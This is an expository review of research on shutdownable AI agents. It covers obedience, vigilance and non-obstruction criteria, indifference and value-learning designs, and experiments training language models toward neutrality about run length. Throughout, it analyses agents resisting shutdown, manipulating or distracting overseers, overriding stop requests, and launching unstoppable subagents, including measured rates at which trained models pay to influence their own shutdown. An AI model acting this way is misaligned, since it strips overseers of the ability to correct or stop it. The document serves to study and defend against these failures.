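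Under some changes to the user's preferences, almost any agent would leave the user worse off than shutdown. A user who enjoys a conversation counts as vigilant even without paying attention, since they have no reason to stop it. If that user came to hate the conversation but never said so, even an obedient assistant would leave them worse off than shutdown. Carey and Everitt therefore concentrate on vigilance-preserving changes. For every outcome of the random events in the model, a human who was vigilant before such a change must still be vigilant after it. A change that makes the user hate the conversation meets this condition only if the user would then say "stop".

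### Obedience and vigilance are equivalent to non-obstruction

Carey and Everitt's Theorem 14 considers every vigilance-preserving change and no others. It states that the non-obstructive policies are then exactly those that are obedient and ensure vigilance. Proving that obedience and vigilance are enough takes three steps:

1. The human is still vigilant after the change, because the theorem considers only changes that preserve vigilance.
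2. The agent is still obedient. Obedience concerns what happens under do(H = 0), which overrides any rule the human uses to make requests, old or new. The new values make no difference either, because utility comes after shutdown in the diagram and cannot affect it.
3. Obedience and vigilance together guarantee that the human does at least as well as with the agent off, as in the proof of Proposition 6.

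Conversely, Carey and Everitt show that if an agent lacks either property, some vigilance-preserving change makes it obstructive. Two invented examples illustrate how.

First, suppose an assistant fails to ensure vigilance. A conversation is worth +1 to 99 users in 100 and −1 to the other user, who knows they dislike it but is distracted by the assistant from saying "stop". The average is 0.98, which is better than the 0 they would get from shutdown. Now change the hundredth user's values so that the conversation is worth −200 to them, and leave everyone's requests as they were. Everyone who was vigilant before still is, but the average falls to 0.99 − 2 = −1.01.

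The second example uses the earlier assistant, which stops for irritated users but would ignore a contented user's request to stop. It ensures vigilance but is not fully obedient. With equal numbers of each kind of user, the average is 0.5. Now suppose the contented users change their minds, ask it to stop, and lose 3 if it continues. They are vigilant, since they ask, but the assistant ignores them and the average falls to −1.5. This assistant can be weakly instructable, so weak instructability does not guarantee non-obstruction.

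The loss in the proof can be arbitrarily large, so any nonzero chance of a lapse is enough to make an agent obstructive. Carey and Everitt use this to justify requiring obedience and vigilance with probability one.

That justification depends on considering every possible set of values, including values under which one unwanted conversation causes an arbitrarily large loss. If we consider only losses of up to 99 in the first example, the assistant passes despite its lapses, because 0.99 − 0.99 is 0. A developer who can defend a limit on people's possible losses could therefore accept a small failure rate. Such a limit is hard to defend for advanced agents, because the worst losses may be enormous.

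Carey and Everitt conclude that the theorem partly confirms Dennis's conjecture. Obedience and vigilance are the only way to be non-obstructive under all vigilance-preserving changes, but an agent may be non-obstructive without them if fewer changes are considered.

### A user who wants to be obeyed

Shutdown alignment does not guarantee non-obstruction under vigilance-preserving changes (Proposition 15). Carey and Everitt show this by imagining that the inverting assistant's users no longer care about the conversation and just want the assistant to obey them. One way to represent this is to give users +1 if the assistant's state matches their request and −1 if it does not. They make the same requests as before:

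| User's original view | Request | Assistant | Original utility | Utility if they want obedience | The same, with the assistant off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the conversation | Stop | Continues | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Dislikes the conversation | Continue | Stops | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |

The change preserves vigilance because shutdown would now be better only for the users in the first row, who are already asking for it. But the assistant disobeys everyone, so its users get −1, compared with 0 if it were off. An assistant that left them alone and did as they asked would give them +1.

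The inverting assistant was aligned with one particular set of values. It treated requests only as evidence of those values, so it kept serving the old values after they changed. An obedient agent follows requests whether or not it knows that the values have changed.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that shutdown alignment might be enough under some narrower restriction on the changes. Even then, it would have no advantage over shutdown instructability, because every shutdown instructable agent is also shutdown aligned and would pass under the same restriction.

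### What counts as "off"

A non-obstructive agent can still make itself indispensable, because non-obstruction doesn't require caution. The assistant that took over everyone's medication reminders was obedient and its users were vigilant, so it is non-obstructive by Theorem 14, even though their utility averaged −1. Users who change their minds can still stop the assistant, but they can't return to the position they were in before they used it.

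The formal baseline allows this because U_off includes everything the agent did before the request. Turner's original baseline is never switching the agent on. By that standard the medication assistant is obstructive, because its users would have had 0 without it. But Turner's baseline depends on how badly things would have gone without the agent, so an agent that caused a disaster would pass if people faced an equally bad one anyway.

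The choice of baseline also matters when an AI acts quickly. Turner noted that an AI could be willing to accept correction and still act too fast for anyone to correct it. Suppose the chat assistant sends a user's employer an insulting message before the user can say "stop". The damage lowers E[U] and E[U_off] by the same amount, so the formal version does not count it, but a comparison with never using the assistant would.

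Non-obstruction, like vigilance, does not rule out withholding information. The assistant that hid from users how long they had been talking is obedient and ensures vigilance, so it is also non-obstructive. The guarantee protects people who change their minds and act on what they know, but not those who would have changed their minds if they had known more.

### Working without supervision

The main argument for shutdown alignment is that nobody can watch an agent all the time. Carey and Everitt count the need for constant supervision as a drawback of shutdown instructability. Under some proposals, such as "fiduciary AI", a system would instead act on its overseer's values without necessarily waiting for instructions. If a student falls asleep while an assistant is answering their messages, a shutdown-aligned assistant will stop once its replies start to do harm, but one that only obeys instructions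 may continue until the student wakes up.

This is a good reason to want an agent that can stop on its own initiative, but not to give up obedience. An obedient agent that is also shutdown aligned ensures vigilance even if its overseer is asleep, because the overseer never needs to ask it to stop. Dropping obedience lets an agent refuse a request to stop when it thinks the human is mistaken.

The value of that freedom depends on how well the agent knows what people want. Carey and Everitt note that it would typically infer their preferences from earlier interactions or other data. If the inference is wrong, asking the agent to stop is the obvious way to correct it, but an agent that trusts its inference will refuse the request in just those cases.

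An agent can instead stop whenever asked and use its own judgement only to stop more often. Suppose half of all users like the conversation (+1), the rest dislike it (now −3), and stopping scores 0. Users ask for the right thing nine times in ten, the assistant judges correctly nine times in ten, and their errors are independent. Following only the user's request or only the assistant's judgement gives an average of 0.3. If the assistant stops when either favours stopping, the average rises to 0.39. More of the happy users lose their conversation, but only 1% of the unhappy ones remain in theirs, instead of 10%. If an unwanted conversation scores −1 instead, both approaches average 0.4.

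This assistant is fully obedient, and both criteria allow it to shut down more often than necessary. It is still not shutdown-aligned, because it sometimes fails to stop when it should. But a mistake in its model of the user can no longer lead it to override a request.

### Verdict on the eight failures

Non-obstruction here covers all vigilance-preserving changes, so it is equivalent to obedience and vigilance. Neither criterion includes caution.

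| Failure | Shutdown alignment | Non-obstruction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored request | Excluded in part | Excluded | An aligned agent must stop when stopping is better, but may refuse other requests. A non-obstructive agent must obey them all. |
| Blocked request | Permitted | Excluded in part | An aligned agent may block every request if it stops when it should. A non-obstructive one may prevent only requests the human does not need to make. |
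| Misled overseer | Permitted | Excluded in part | An aligned agent may manipulate the human and then stop at the right time anyway. A non-obstructive one may still withhold facts if continuing looks better on average without them. |
| Self-caused shutdown | Permitted | Permitted | Both criteria allow unnecessary shutdowns, including harmful ones. |
| Surviving subagents | Excluded in part | Excluded | An aligned agent's subagents must stop when shutdown is the better option. A non-obstructive agent's must stop on every request. |
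| Neglected switch | Permitted | Excluded | An aligned agent can stop without a working switch. A non-obstructive one must keep requests effective. |
| Costly shutdown | Permitted | Permitted | Both criteria compare the agent with shutdown, however bad the agent has made it. |
| Useless agent | Permitted | Permitted | An agent that is always off does exactly as well as shutdown. |

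## How known agent designs fare against shutdown instructability

Shutdown instructability describes how an agent should behave, but a designer also needs a way to build such an agent. Carey and Everitt examined four designs, three proposed by others and one of their own, and proved that each produces an agent that behaves well under certain conditions. Many of these conditions concern the human or the environment, so a designer can't simply build them in.

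In the table, U_N and U_S are again the agent's utility functions for its normal task and for shutting down, and U is the human's utility.

| Design | What the agent maximises | What it achieves if its conditions hold |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | At first U_N, as if no request will come; after a request, U_S | Weak shutdown instructability |
| Causal indifference | U_N with the request set to "continue", plus U_S with the request set to "shut down" | Full shutdown instructability |
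| Value learning | U, which the agent has to infer | Shutdown alignment |
| Constrained optimisation | U_N, but only among policies that meet all three conditions | Full shutdown instructability |

For the two indifference designs, Carey and Everitt set U_S to 0 if the agent and all its subagents shut down and to −k otherwise, where k is a large penalty.

### Utility indifference

The compensating term in utility indifference makes the agent choose its first act, D1, to maximise

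E[U_N | H = 1]

as though nobody will ask it to stop. At D2 the agent weighs U_N against U_S according to how likely it thinks it is that someone has made a request. The size of k therefore matters when requests are hard to hear. Suppose continuing is worth 60 to the chat assistant if the user has not asked it to stop, and the assistant thinks there is a probability q that they have. Continuing is then worth 60(1 − q) − kq, and stopping is worth 0. With k = 540, the assistant stops once q exceeds 10%, and with k = 5,940, once q exceeds 1%. A larger penalty makes it miss fewer requests but also stop more often for no reason.

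Proposition 16 states that, for a large enough k, utility indifference produces a weakly shutdown instructable policy if four conditions hold:

1. Every first act that maximises E[U_N | H = 1] ensures vigilance.
2. After any such act, the agent is still able to obey the requests that actually occur.
3. Whatever the agent's policy, there is some chance of a request and some chance of none.
4. Whatever the agent's policy, E[U_off] ≥ 0.

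Conditions 1 and 4 assume vigilance and caution, so the design itself contributes just obedience, and only if condition 2 holds. The assistant that saved a minute by launching an unstoppable helper violates condition 2, because no response at D2 can then stop the helper.

Even when all four conditions hold, the result is only weak shutdown instructability. If users are content and never ask the assistant to stop, a policy of ignoring such requests does not lower its expected utility, so the design gives it no reason to obey them.

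### Causal indifference

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, replaces the conditional expectation with interventions. The agent maximises

E[U_N | do(H = 1)] + E[U_S | do(H = 0)]

The agent plans for two worlds, one in which somebody has set the request to "continue" and one in which somebody has set it to "shut down". Its first action affects how well things go in each world but not the weight given to each world, so it gains nothing by influencing the request.

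The second term makes the agent prepare for shutdown. With k = 1,000, an assistant scores 59 + 0 = 59 if its helper is stoppable and 60 − 1,000 = −940 if its helper is unstoppable. The assistant therefore spends the extra minute making the helper stoppable.

Proposition 17 requires only that some obedient policy exists and that, for every sufficiently large k, the policies that maximise the score ensure vigilance and are cautious. The agent then meets the full definition for some k. It would obey a request to stop even from contented users who would never make one, because do(H = 0) includes them. The agent needs only one first act that preserves its ability to obey, whereas utility indifference requires every first act it might choose to preserve it.

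This design also gives an answer to how much of its normal task an agent should sacrifice to stay stoppable, which Soares and colleagues left open. Suppose the assistant's stop mechanism fails once in 1,000 requests, and the assistant can eliminate that risk by spending 40 of its 60 minutes on checks. The checks are worth it only if k/1,000 exceeds 40, so k must be above 40,000. Since obedience requires certainty, the designer has to set k that high, and the assistant gives up two thirds of its work, however rarely anyone asks it to stop. If no amount of checking brings the risk to exactly zero, no obedient policy exists and the proposition does not apply. Raising k further then only makes the assistant spend more time on checks.

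### A distraction that pays

Both propositions assume that an agent with no interest in influencing the request will leave the human vigilant. This assumption fails in Carey and Everitt's Example 25, where manipulating the human earns the agent a bonus γ unrelated to shutdown.

For the chat assistant, the bonus might be for opening with a quiz. Half the users like the conversation (+1) and half dislike it (−3), and stopping is worth 0. After a plain opening, everyone who dislikes the conversation asks the assistant to stop, so the average is 0.5. The quiz distracts half of these users, who forget to ask. The average becomes

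½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−3) = −¼

which is worse than having no assistant at all.

Both designs choose the quiz. If continuing is worth 1 to the assistant, it scores 1 + γ with the quiz and 1 without it, so any positive bonus γ leads it to choose the quiz. The shutdown term of causal indifference doesn't change the comparison, because the assistant obeys after either opening. Increasing k doesn't help either, because the assistant already stops for everyone who asks.

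The designers could remove the bonus, but they would first have to know that the quiz distracts people. They would also have to know whether anything else the assistant's task rewards has the same effect.

The payoffs above correct an apparent error in the paper. Its formula for the human's utility while the agent runs is 3l − 4, where l is 1 for users who want to continue and 0 for the rest. This gives −1 even to users who want to continue, and the average is not the stated −¼. The formula 4l − 3 gives the payoffs used here and that average. The printed rule for requests also swaps "and" and "or", so it doesn't match the behaviour described in the text.

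### Value learning and the off-switch game

Unlike indifference designs, which stop the agent from caring about the shutdown request, value learning makes the agent care about what the human wants. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the agent maximises E[U], the human's expected utility, without knowing what the human values. It has to infer those values from human behaviour, including requests to stop.

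Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues studied the consequences for shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot has an action available whose value to the human, u, it does not know. It can take the action, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the human decide. A rational human who knows u allows the action if u is positive and switches the robot off if it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth

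E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do alone. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks u could be positive or negative, because the human will stop it when u is negative and let it proceed when u is positive.

If the assistant believes that 80% of users like the conversation (+1) and 20% dislike it (−3), continuing without asking is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Letting a rational user decide is worth 0.8. But suppose users choose wrongly with probability e, whichever group they are in. Waiting is then worth 0.8(1 − e) − 0.6e, and the assistant prefers to continue without asking once e exceeds 43%. The limit falls as the assistant becomes more confident:

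| Assistant's confidence that the user likes the conversation | Value of continuing without asking | Value of deferring to a rational user | Error rate above which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 43% |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 14% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 3% |

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise stresses that the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that estimates the human's utilities from the human's signals. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If the human is only boundedly rational, the robot leaves it enabled only if the robot is uncertain. But uncertainty is not sufficient. The table shows that an assistant that is 95% confident still overrides a user who errs 20% of the time.

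Thorstad counts CIRL among the standard answers to the shutdown problem but notes that Neth disputed it in 2025. The argument is that a shutdown request is credible evidence that continuing could end very badly, so an agent that cares about the outcome has a reason to stop. The argument works best when the agent already takes disaster seriously. If an unwanted conversation means a loss of 3,000 instead of 3, even the assistant that is 99% confident would rather switch itself off than continue without asking. An agent that gives disaster too little probability has no such reason to stop.

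Uncertainty also shrinks as an agent learns. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an agent that regards its goal as settled has a reason to make an override less likely, even if the goal is human welfare. Such a goal rules out killing everyone, but it may not rule out influencing the few people who control the switch, since their welfare is a small part of the total. Clark allows an exception if the agent expects the override to correct its mistakes in pursuing the goal. An agent that is uncertain about its own competence could therefore remain deferential after it has learned what people want, but the designer would have to make sure that this uncertainty lasts.

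### When value learning leads to alignment

CIRL aims at shutdown alignment rather than obedience. Proposition 18 states that a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned under four conditions:

1. The agent's observations tell it what the human values.
2. Its decision determines whether it shuts down.
3. The human never requests shutdown when continuing would be better.
4. The agent knows everything the human knows when deciding whether to request shutdown.

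If the human would be better off with the agent off, the agent can tell, and it increases U by shutting down. This argument doesn't use condition 3, which matters for obedience. If people request shutdown only when they need it, an aligned agent has a reason to grant every request.

Real users will often violate these conditions. Carey and Everitt cite 2017 work by Smitha Milli and colleagues in which CIRL agents may ignore people who are less than rational. They also cite a 2018 paper by Carey in which the agents may ignore people because the agents' prior (their initial beliefs) was inaccurate.

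Suppose half of all users dislike the conversation, but the assistant's prior probability that a user dislikes it is only 0.1%. Users ask for the wrong thing 5% of the time, and the assistant knows this. When a user says "stop", the assistant raises its estimate that they dislike the conversation to about 1.9%. It concludes that the user has probably made a mistake, values continuing at about 0.93, and carries on. It continues with every user, so the true average value is −1. With a correct prior it would obey, and the average would be 0.4.

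If the user asks again, and the assistant treats the repeated request as independent evidence, it will stop. But if its prior gives zero probability to users disliking the conversation, no number of requests will make it stop.

An agent can also disobey because it knows more than the human, even if the human is rational and the agent's beliefs are accurate. The earlier assistant could tell which tenth of its conversations would help. A value learner in its position would also ignore a tenth of all shutdown requests, because this gives users an average value of 0.1 instead of 0. The off-switch game result avoids this problem by assuming that the human knows the action's value.

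Caution is not guaranteed either. Suppose the assistant can take over a user's medication reminders, which raises the value of continuing from 1 to 2 but lowers the value of shutdown from 0 to −4. A value learner that is sure the user will want it to continue takes over the reminders, because it maximises U and expects never to receive U_off.

### A value learner that manipulates

In Carey and Everitt's Example 26, a value learner manipulates a human because it believes it can still work out what the human wants. The text and the figure describe one of the example's two models differently, and the utility of −2/3 given for a mistaken agent does not follow from the printed formula. The version below keeps the idea but uses different numbers.

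A user is equally likely to want to stop, to study or to chat. The right activity is worth 1, the wrong one −1, and stopping 0. After a plain opening, users ask for what they want. The assistant can instead use a confusing but entertaining opening, which adds 0.1 to the user's utility whenever the conversation continues. This opening garbles requests. The assistant believes that users who want to stop will say "study", those who want to study will say "chat", and those who want to chat will say "stop", so it reverses the mix-up. The right half of the table shows what happens if the opening actually garbles requests in the other direction.

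| User wants to | Says, as expected | Assistant | Utility | Says, in reality | Assistant | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | "Study" | Stops | 0 | "Chat" | Studies | −0.9 |
| Study | "Chat" | Studies | 1.1 | "Stop" | Chats | −0.9 |
| Chat | "Stop" | Chats | 1.1 | "Study" | Stops | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.73 | | | −0.6 |

An assistant that opens plainly and does as users ask gives them 0.67 in either case. The value learner prefers the bewildering opening if it is more than 95% sure of the direction. Compared with the plain opening, this gives users 0.07 more if the learner is right and 1.27 less if it is wrong, in which case they would have been better off with the learner switched off.

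Carey and Everitt present their example as a failure of non-obstruction under a vigilance-preserving change. In this version, reversing the direction doesn't preserve vigilance, because users who want to stop would then say "chat". But the assistant is obstructive under another change, in which it is right about the direction and the users who wanted to chat now want to stop and lose 3 if the conversation continues. They already say "stop", so they are vigilant. The assistant chats with them anyway, and the average falls to (0 + 1.1 − 3)/3 = −0.63.

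### Constrained optimisation

Carey and Everitt's own design builds the definition into the algorithm. The agent maximises E[U_N] subject to the constraints of obedience, vigilance and caution.

According to Proposition 19, the algorithm's result is shutdown instructable if at least one policy satisfies the constraints. The proof is immediate because the constraints are the definition of shutdown instructability. An assistant that is always off usually satisfies them, so the algorithm will often have a policy to choose, though perhaps not a useful one. If the designer replaces the constraints with the condition for shutdown alignment, the algorithm guarantees only shutdown alignment.

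Optimisation can still push the agent towards the worst behaviour the constraints allow. Both the assistant that hid from users how long they had been talking and the version that did not were shutdown instructable. If U_N counts minutes of conversation, the algorithm chooses the one that hides the time, because nobody stops it, even though its users are worse off on average.

### The circularity objection

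The algorithm needs the human's utility function, U, to apply the vigilance and caution constraints. It must compare E[U | x] with E[U_off | x] to determine whether the human needs to request shutdown, and calculate E[U_off] to check caution. But a designer who knew U could simply build an agent that maximises it.

Carey and Everitt raise this objection too. They reply that instructability could still protect people whose values change, but their main reply is that the definition gives other methods a target. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the overseer, or developers could train an agent to explain its plans in detail. Indifference methods could reduce the incentive to lie, and interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, could help detect lies. Designers could make an agent more cautious by penalising large or irreversible effects. None of these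 methods requires a complete account of human values.

This reply is reasonable because the constraints require less information than the objection suggests. Obedience does not depend on U, although the designer has to define shutdown. Caution requires knowing only the value of shutdown. Vigilance requires knowing only which of two options is better, and an overseer who requests shutdown too often is still vigilant. A designer could therefore use a pessimistic estimate of U and have the overseer stop the agent whenever in doubt. This would make the agent less useful but would not require the true utility function.

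The requirement of certainty is harder to meet, because debate and interpretability will sometimes miss things. A method that is merely reliable can still support a weaker guarantee. Let q be the probability that the human needs to request shutdown and fails to, and let M be the most they can lose by this compared with shutdown. For an agent that always obeys, the reasoning behind Proposition 6 gives

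E[U] ≥ E[U_off] − qM

The agent is therefore beneficial if shutdown is worth at least qM. If q is one in 1,000 and M is 3,000, shutdown has to leave the human at 3 or more, rather than just at the neutral level of 0.

To use this, a developer needs evidence about both q and M. Showing with 95% confidence that q is below one in 3,000 takes about 9,000 independent trials without a lapse, and the result applies only to similar users and situations. Trials provide little evidence about M, because the worst possible loss may never occur in a test.

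Approximate checks also become less reliable when an algorithm searches for the best policy that passes them. Three checks that each miss 10% of bad policies would together miss only one in 1,000 if their errors were independent. But if manipulation increases U_N, the search will tend to select any manipulative policies that all three checks miss. The algorithm may therefore choose a bad policy even if only a tiny share of bad policies pass the checks.

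## Neutrality about how long the agent runs

Designers may never manage to write down what people value or to teach it to an agent. The philosopher Elliott Thornley therefore looked for a criterion that doesn't mention human values. He proposes training agents to have no preference about how long they run, so that even an agent with the wrong goals would have no reason to resist shutdown.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) replaces the five desiderata with three requirements. The agent must obey the button, which matches desideratum 1, and must not prevent or cause a press, which combines desiderata 2 and 3. It must also be competent, which is looser than desideratum 5 because an agent can be competent without maximising a utility function. No requirement covers desideratum 4, on subagents, and Thornley notes that he also leaves out repairing the button and accepting modification.

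### An agent with a preference will interfere

Thornley's First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press, not what happens afterwards. The theorem makes six assumptions:

1. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
2. The agent thinks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would do next.
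3. It does not mind tampering with the button as such, only what results.
4. If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it does not care how probability is divided between them.
5. Its preferences are transitive: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
6. It prefers one outcome to another exactly when it also prefers a higher chance of the first.

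Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome without a press will reliably try to prevent one, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause one. If manipulation wastes no time, the chat assistant's plain, clinging and provoking openings fit this setting, and the assistant will cling if it would rather carry on and provoke if it would rather stop. The theorem covers more agents than the 2015 results, which assumed that the agent maximises expected utility.

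The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed, but the Second Theorem shows that agents with complete preferences rarely lack such a preference. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts when the runs are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one of the runs.

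Requiring an agent to give something up to interfere with the shutdown button does not reliably deter it. According to the Third Theorem, an agent with even a little patience will in some cases sacrifice something now to influence the button later, and more patient agents will sacrifice more. Thornley also does not expect designers to be able to train agents to reliably dislike tampering, because tampering is a complicated concept. He later pointed out that an agent is resisting shutdown if it avoids it by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids it by satisfying its user.

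### Ties and gaps

Thornley's remedy is to give up completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If it is indifferent, even the slightest improvement to one option makes it prefer that option, but if it has a preferential gap, some improvements still leave it without a preference.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) uses ice cream to illustrate a gap in preferences. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No utility function can represent this pattern, because it would have to assign pistachio the same number as each mint flavour while assigning the two mint flavours different numbers.

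The proposed agent has such gaps between all runs of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one possible run, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. The agent still has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length. The chat assistant would prefer a good hour of conversation to a dull hour, but it would have no preference between an hour of conversation and stopping after a minute, however good the hour was.

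"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and has no preference between them if it would choose at random.

A series of trades can leave an agent with incomplete preferences paying for something it could have had for free. This known risk might give the agent a reason to fill in the missing preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but a designer only needs it to be possible.

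### From random choice to neutrality

An agent that chooses at random between short and long runs sounds as if it would resist shutdown half the time. Thornley argues that it would never resist when resistance has a cost:

1. In the real world, the agent is never certain how long it will run. Resisting might give it a 99% chance of a long run and allowing shutdown a 1% chance, but both lengths remain possible either way. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never revise that, whatever evidence it later saw, so a competent agent avoids doing so.
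2. The agent has no preference between the lengths themselves.
3. A competent agent does not pay to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference among them. If you are equally happy with every flavour on a prize wheel, you won't bribe the ice cream seller to bias the spin.
4. The agent therefore never pays to make a longer or shorter run more likely.

Thornley calls this last property Neutrality. An option has a cost in this sense if it is worse than the alternative for at least one possible run length and better for none. His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and can give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

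| Choice | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent compares the options one column at a time, finds that resisting yields one fewer paperclip in each, and allows shutdown. Likewise, a neutral chat assistant chooses the plain opening over the clinging one, because both have the same payoff if the user stops it, and clinging wastes five minutes if the user doesn't. The size of the payoff for shutting down no longer affects the choice.

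When one option is better for short runs and the other for long ones, Neutrality does not settle the choice. Thornley derives a stronger condition for these cases, Neutrality+, by which the agent chooses X over Y if

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

where the sums run over the possible lengths l, the same for both options, and u(X | l) is the value of X given a run of length l. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear, so the agent plans as if it could not affect them. An agent with utility indifference plans as though nobody will press the button, whereas this one still takes early shutdown into account.

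### When resistance is free

Thornley's proof that a neutral agent never resists shutdown assumes that, for every way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good for every run length and better for at least one.

The flattering opening violates this assumption because it both lengthens the conversation and makes users less likely to stop it. If the payoff after a stop is the same with or without flattery, flattery is better for long runs and no worse for short ones. Neutrality then requires the assistant to flatter, as the path-specific objective did. If flattery neither gained nor lost any time, Neutrality would allow the assistant to flatter or not.

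The assumption also seems to fail if the agent has to carry out the shutdown itself. An assistant that starts closing its windows when told to stop has less time to work than one that ignores the request, however long each one runs. Thornley's button instead sends a signal that causes the shutdown, so the agent only has to not interfere.

A neutral agent leaves things alone, which is not enough when safety requires work. If a wire in the shutdown button corrodes, the agent won't repair it, because it never gives up time to make an early shutdown more likely. Making a helper program stoppable would take a minute from the chat assistant's conversation however long the assistant runs, so it leaves the helper unstoppable.

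In a comment published with a revised version of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a proponent concedes that POST by itself guarantees nothing about subagents, but gives two reasons for optimism. An agent that copies itself produces more neutral agents, and producing capable agents that are not neutral would probably require separate training. A neutral agent also won't give up anything to hide its subagents from people, so people are likely to notice them. The first reason applies to copies but not to the chat assistant's helper, which is an ordinary program that sends messages and can be written without any training.

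### Rewarding variety

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays many rounds in the same small grid, where it collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. A coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

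Here i is the round number, k is the number of available run lengths, and N is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length.

Dividing by m removes the advantage that long runs have because they offer more coins. The factor in front rewards varying the length of the run. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the short run three times in a row gets a factor of 0.85 if it chooses it again and 1.17 if it switches. It can't alternate, because it does not remember earlier rounds and every round looks the same. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can.

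Thornley and colleagues measure the two parts of this behaviour separately. The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l)

With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The usefulness score compares the coins collected, C, with the most that any policy could collect in a run of the same length:

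Usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) × E[C | L = l] / max E[C | L = l]

They prove that any policy that maximises expected DReST reward over two or more rounds gets the highest possible score on both measures. In their experiments, simple agents that learned from a table of situations became both useful and neutral, and did not need many more rounds than ordinary agents to learn to collect coins well. Standard Q-learning is safely interruptible, but it would not work here because it cannot learn to choose at random.

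Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 that came from different designs. They used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, the second of which had learned to disable interruptions in the earlier off-switch test. These are the average test scores over five training runs:

| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
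|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents were less useful than the ordinary ones on the training grids but more useful on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept them from fitting the training grids too closely. Their neutrality was far from perfect, since a score of 0.75 means choosing one of two lengths about 79% of the time.

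### Language models

Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of such grids. On 1,000 new prompts, it chose the long run 436 times and the short run 564 times, and it always chose the best option for that length. They also gave models 100 prompts in which influencing a human overseer would raise the expected reward but lower the reward for any given run length. A model with ordinary training influenced the overseer 91% of the time, and the DReST model did so 47% of the time. The drop is large, but a model that had only learned to answer two-way questions at random would score about the same as the DReST model.

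The revised version of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports a better test. The researchers trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 prompts that covered 40 kinds of task. In the training prompts each option led to a run of known length. In 500 test prompts, the models could instead pay a cost to make a longer run more likely:

| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after | Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
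|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

Random answering cannot explain these results, because it would have raised Llama's average towards 50%, and the average fell. The models had learned something closer to Neutrality from training on POST alone, as Thornley predicted. But Neutrality requires that the agent never pay. If Qwen picked its answers according to these probabilities, it would still pay to influence its shutdown three times in ten.

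Further tests varied how influencing the shutdown affected the model's score. Qwen favoured influencing it when this improved the score for each run length, and was close to indifferent when the score stayed the same. The theory predicts this pattern, so the flattering opening is a problem for trained models as well as theoretical agents. Llama tended to avoid influencing the shutdown even when doing so left its score unchanged or improved it. The researchers count this as overgeneralisation, although an overseer might well prefer it.

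### What a request changes

In June 2026 Thorstad objected that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the street than leave it, but drops it when told to. To describe such behaviour, he adds a step in which a human may request shutdown before the agent decides what to do about the button.

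As in the off-switch game, a shutdown request is evidence that continuing could end badly, so an agent that wanted to continue may now prefer to stop. The theorem still holds, but it then implies that the agent will try to get the shutdown button pressed.

A request to stop also changes how an agent views disabling a button if the agent cares about respecting people's wishes. Such an agent violates the third assumption, so the theorem no longer applies.

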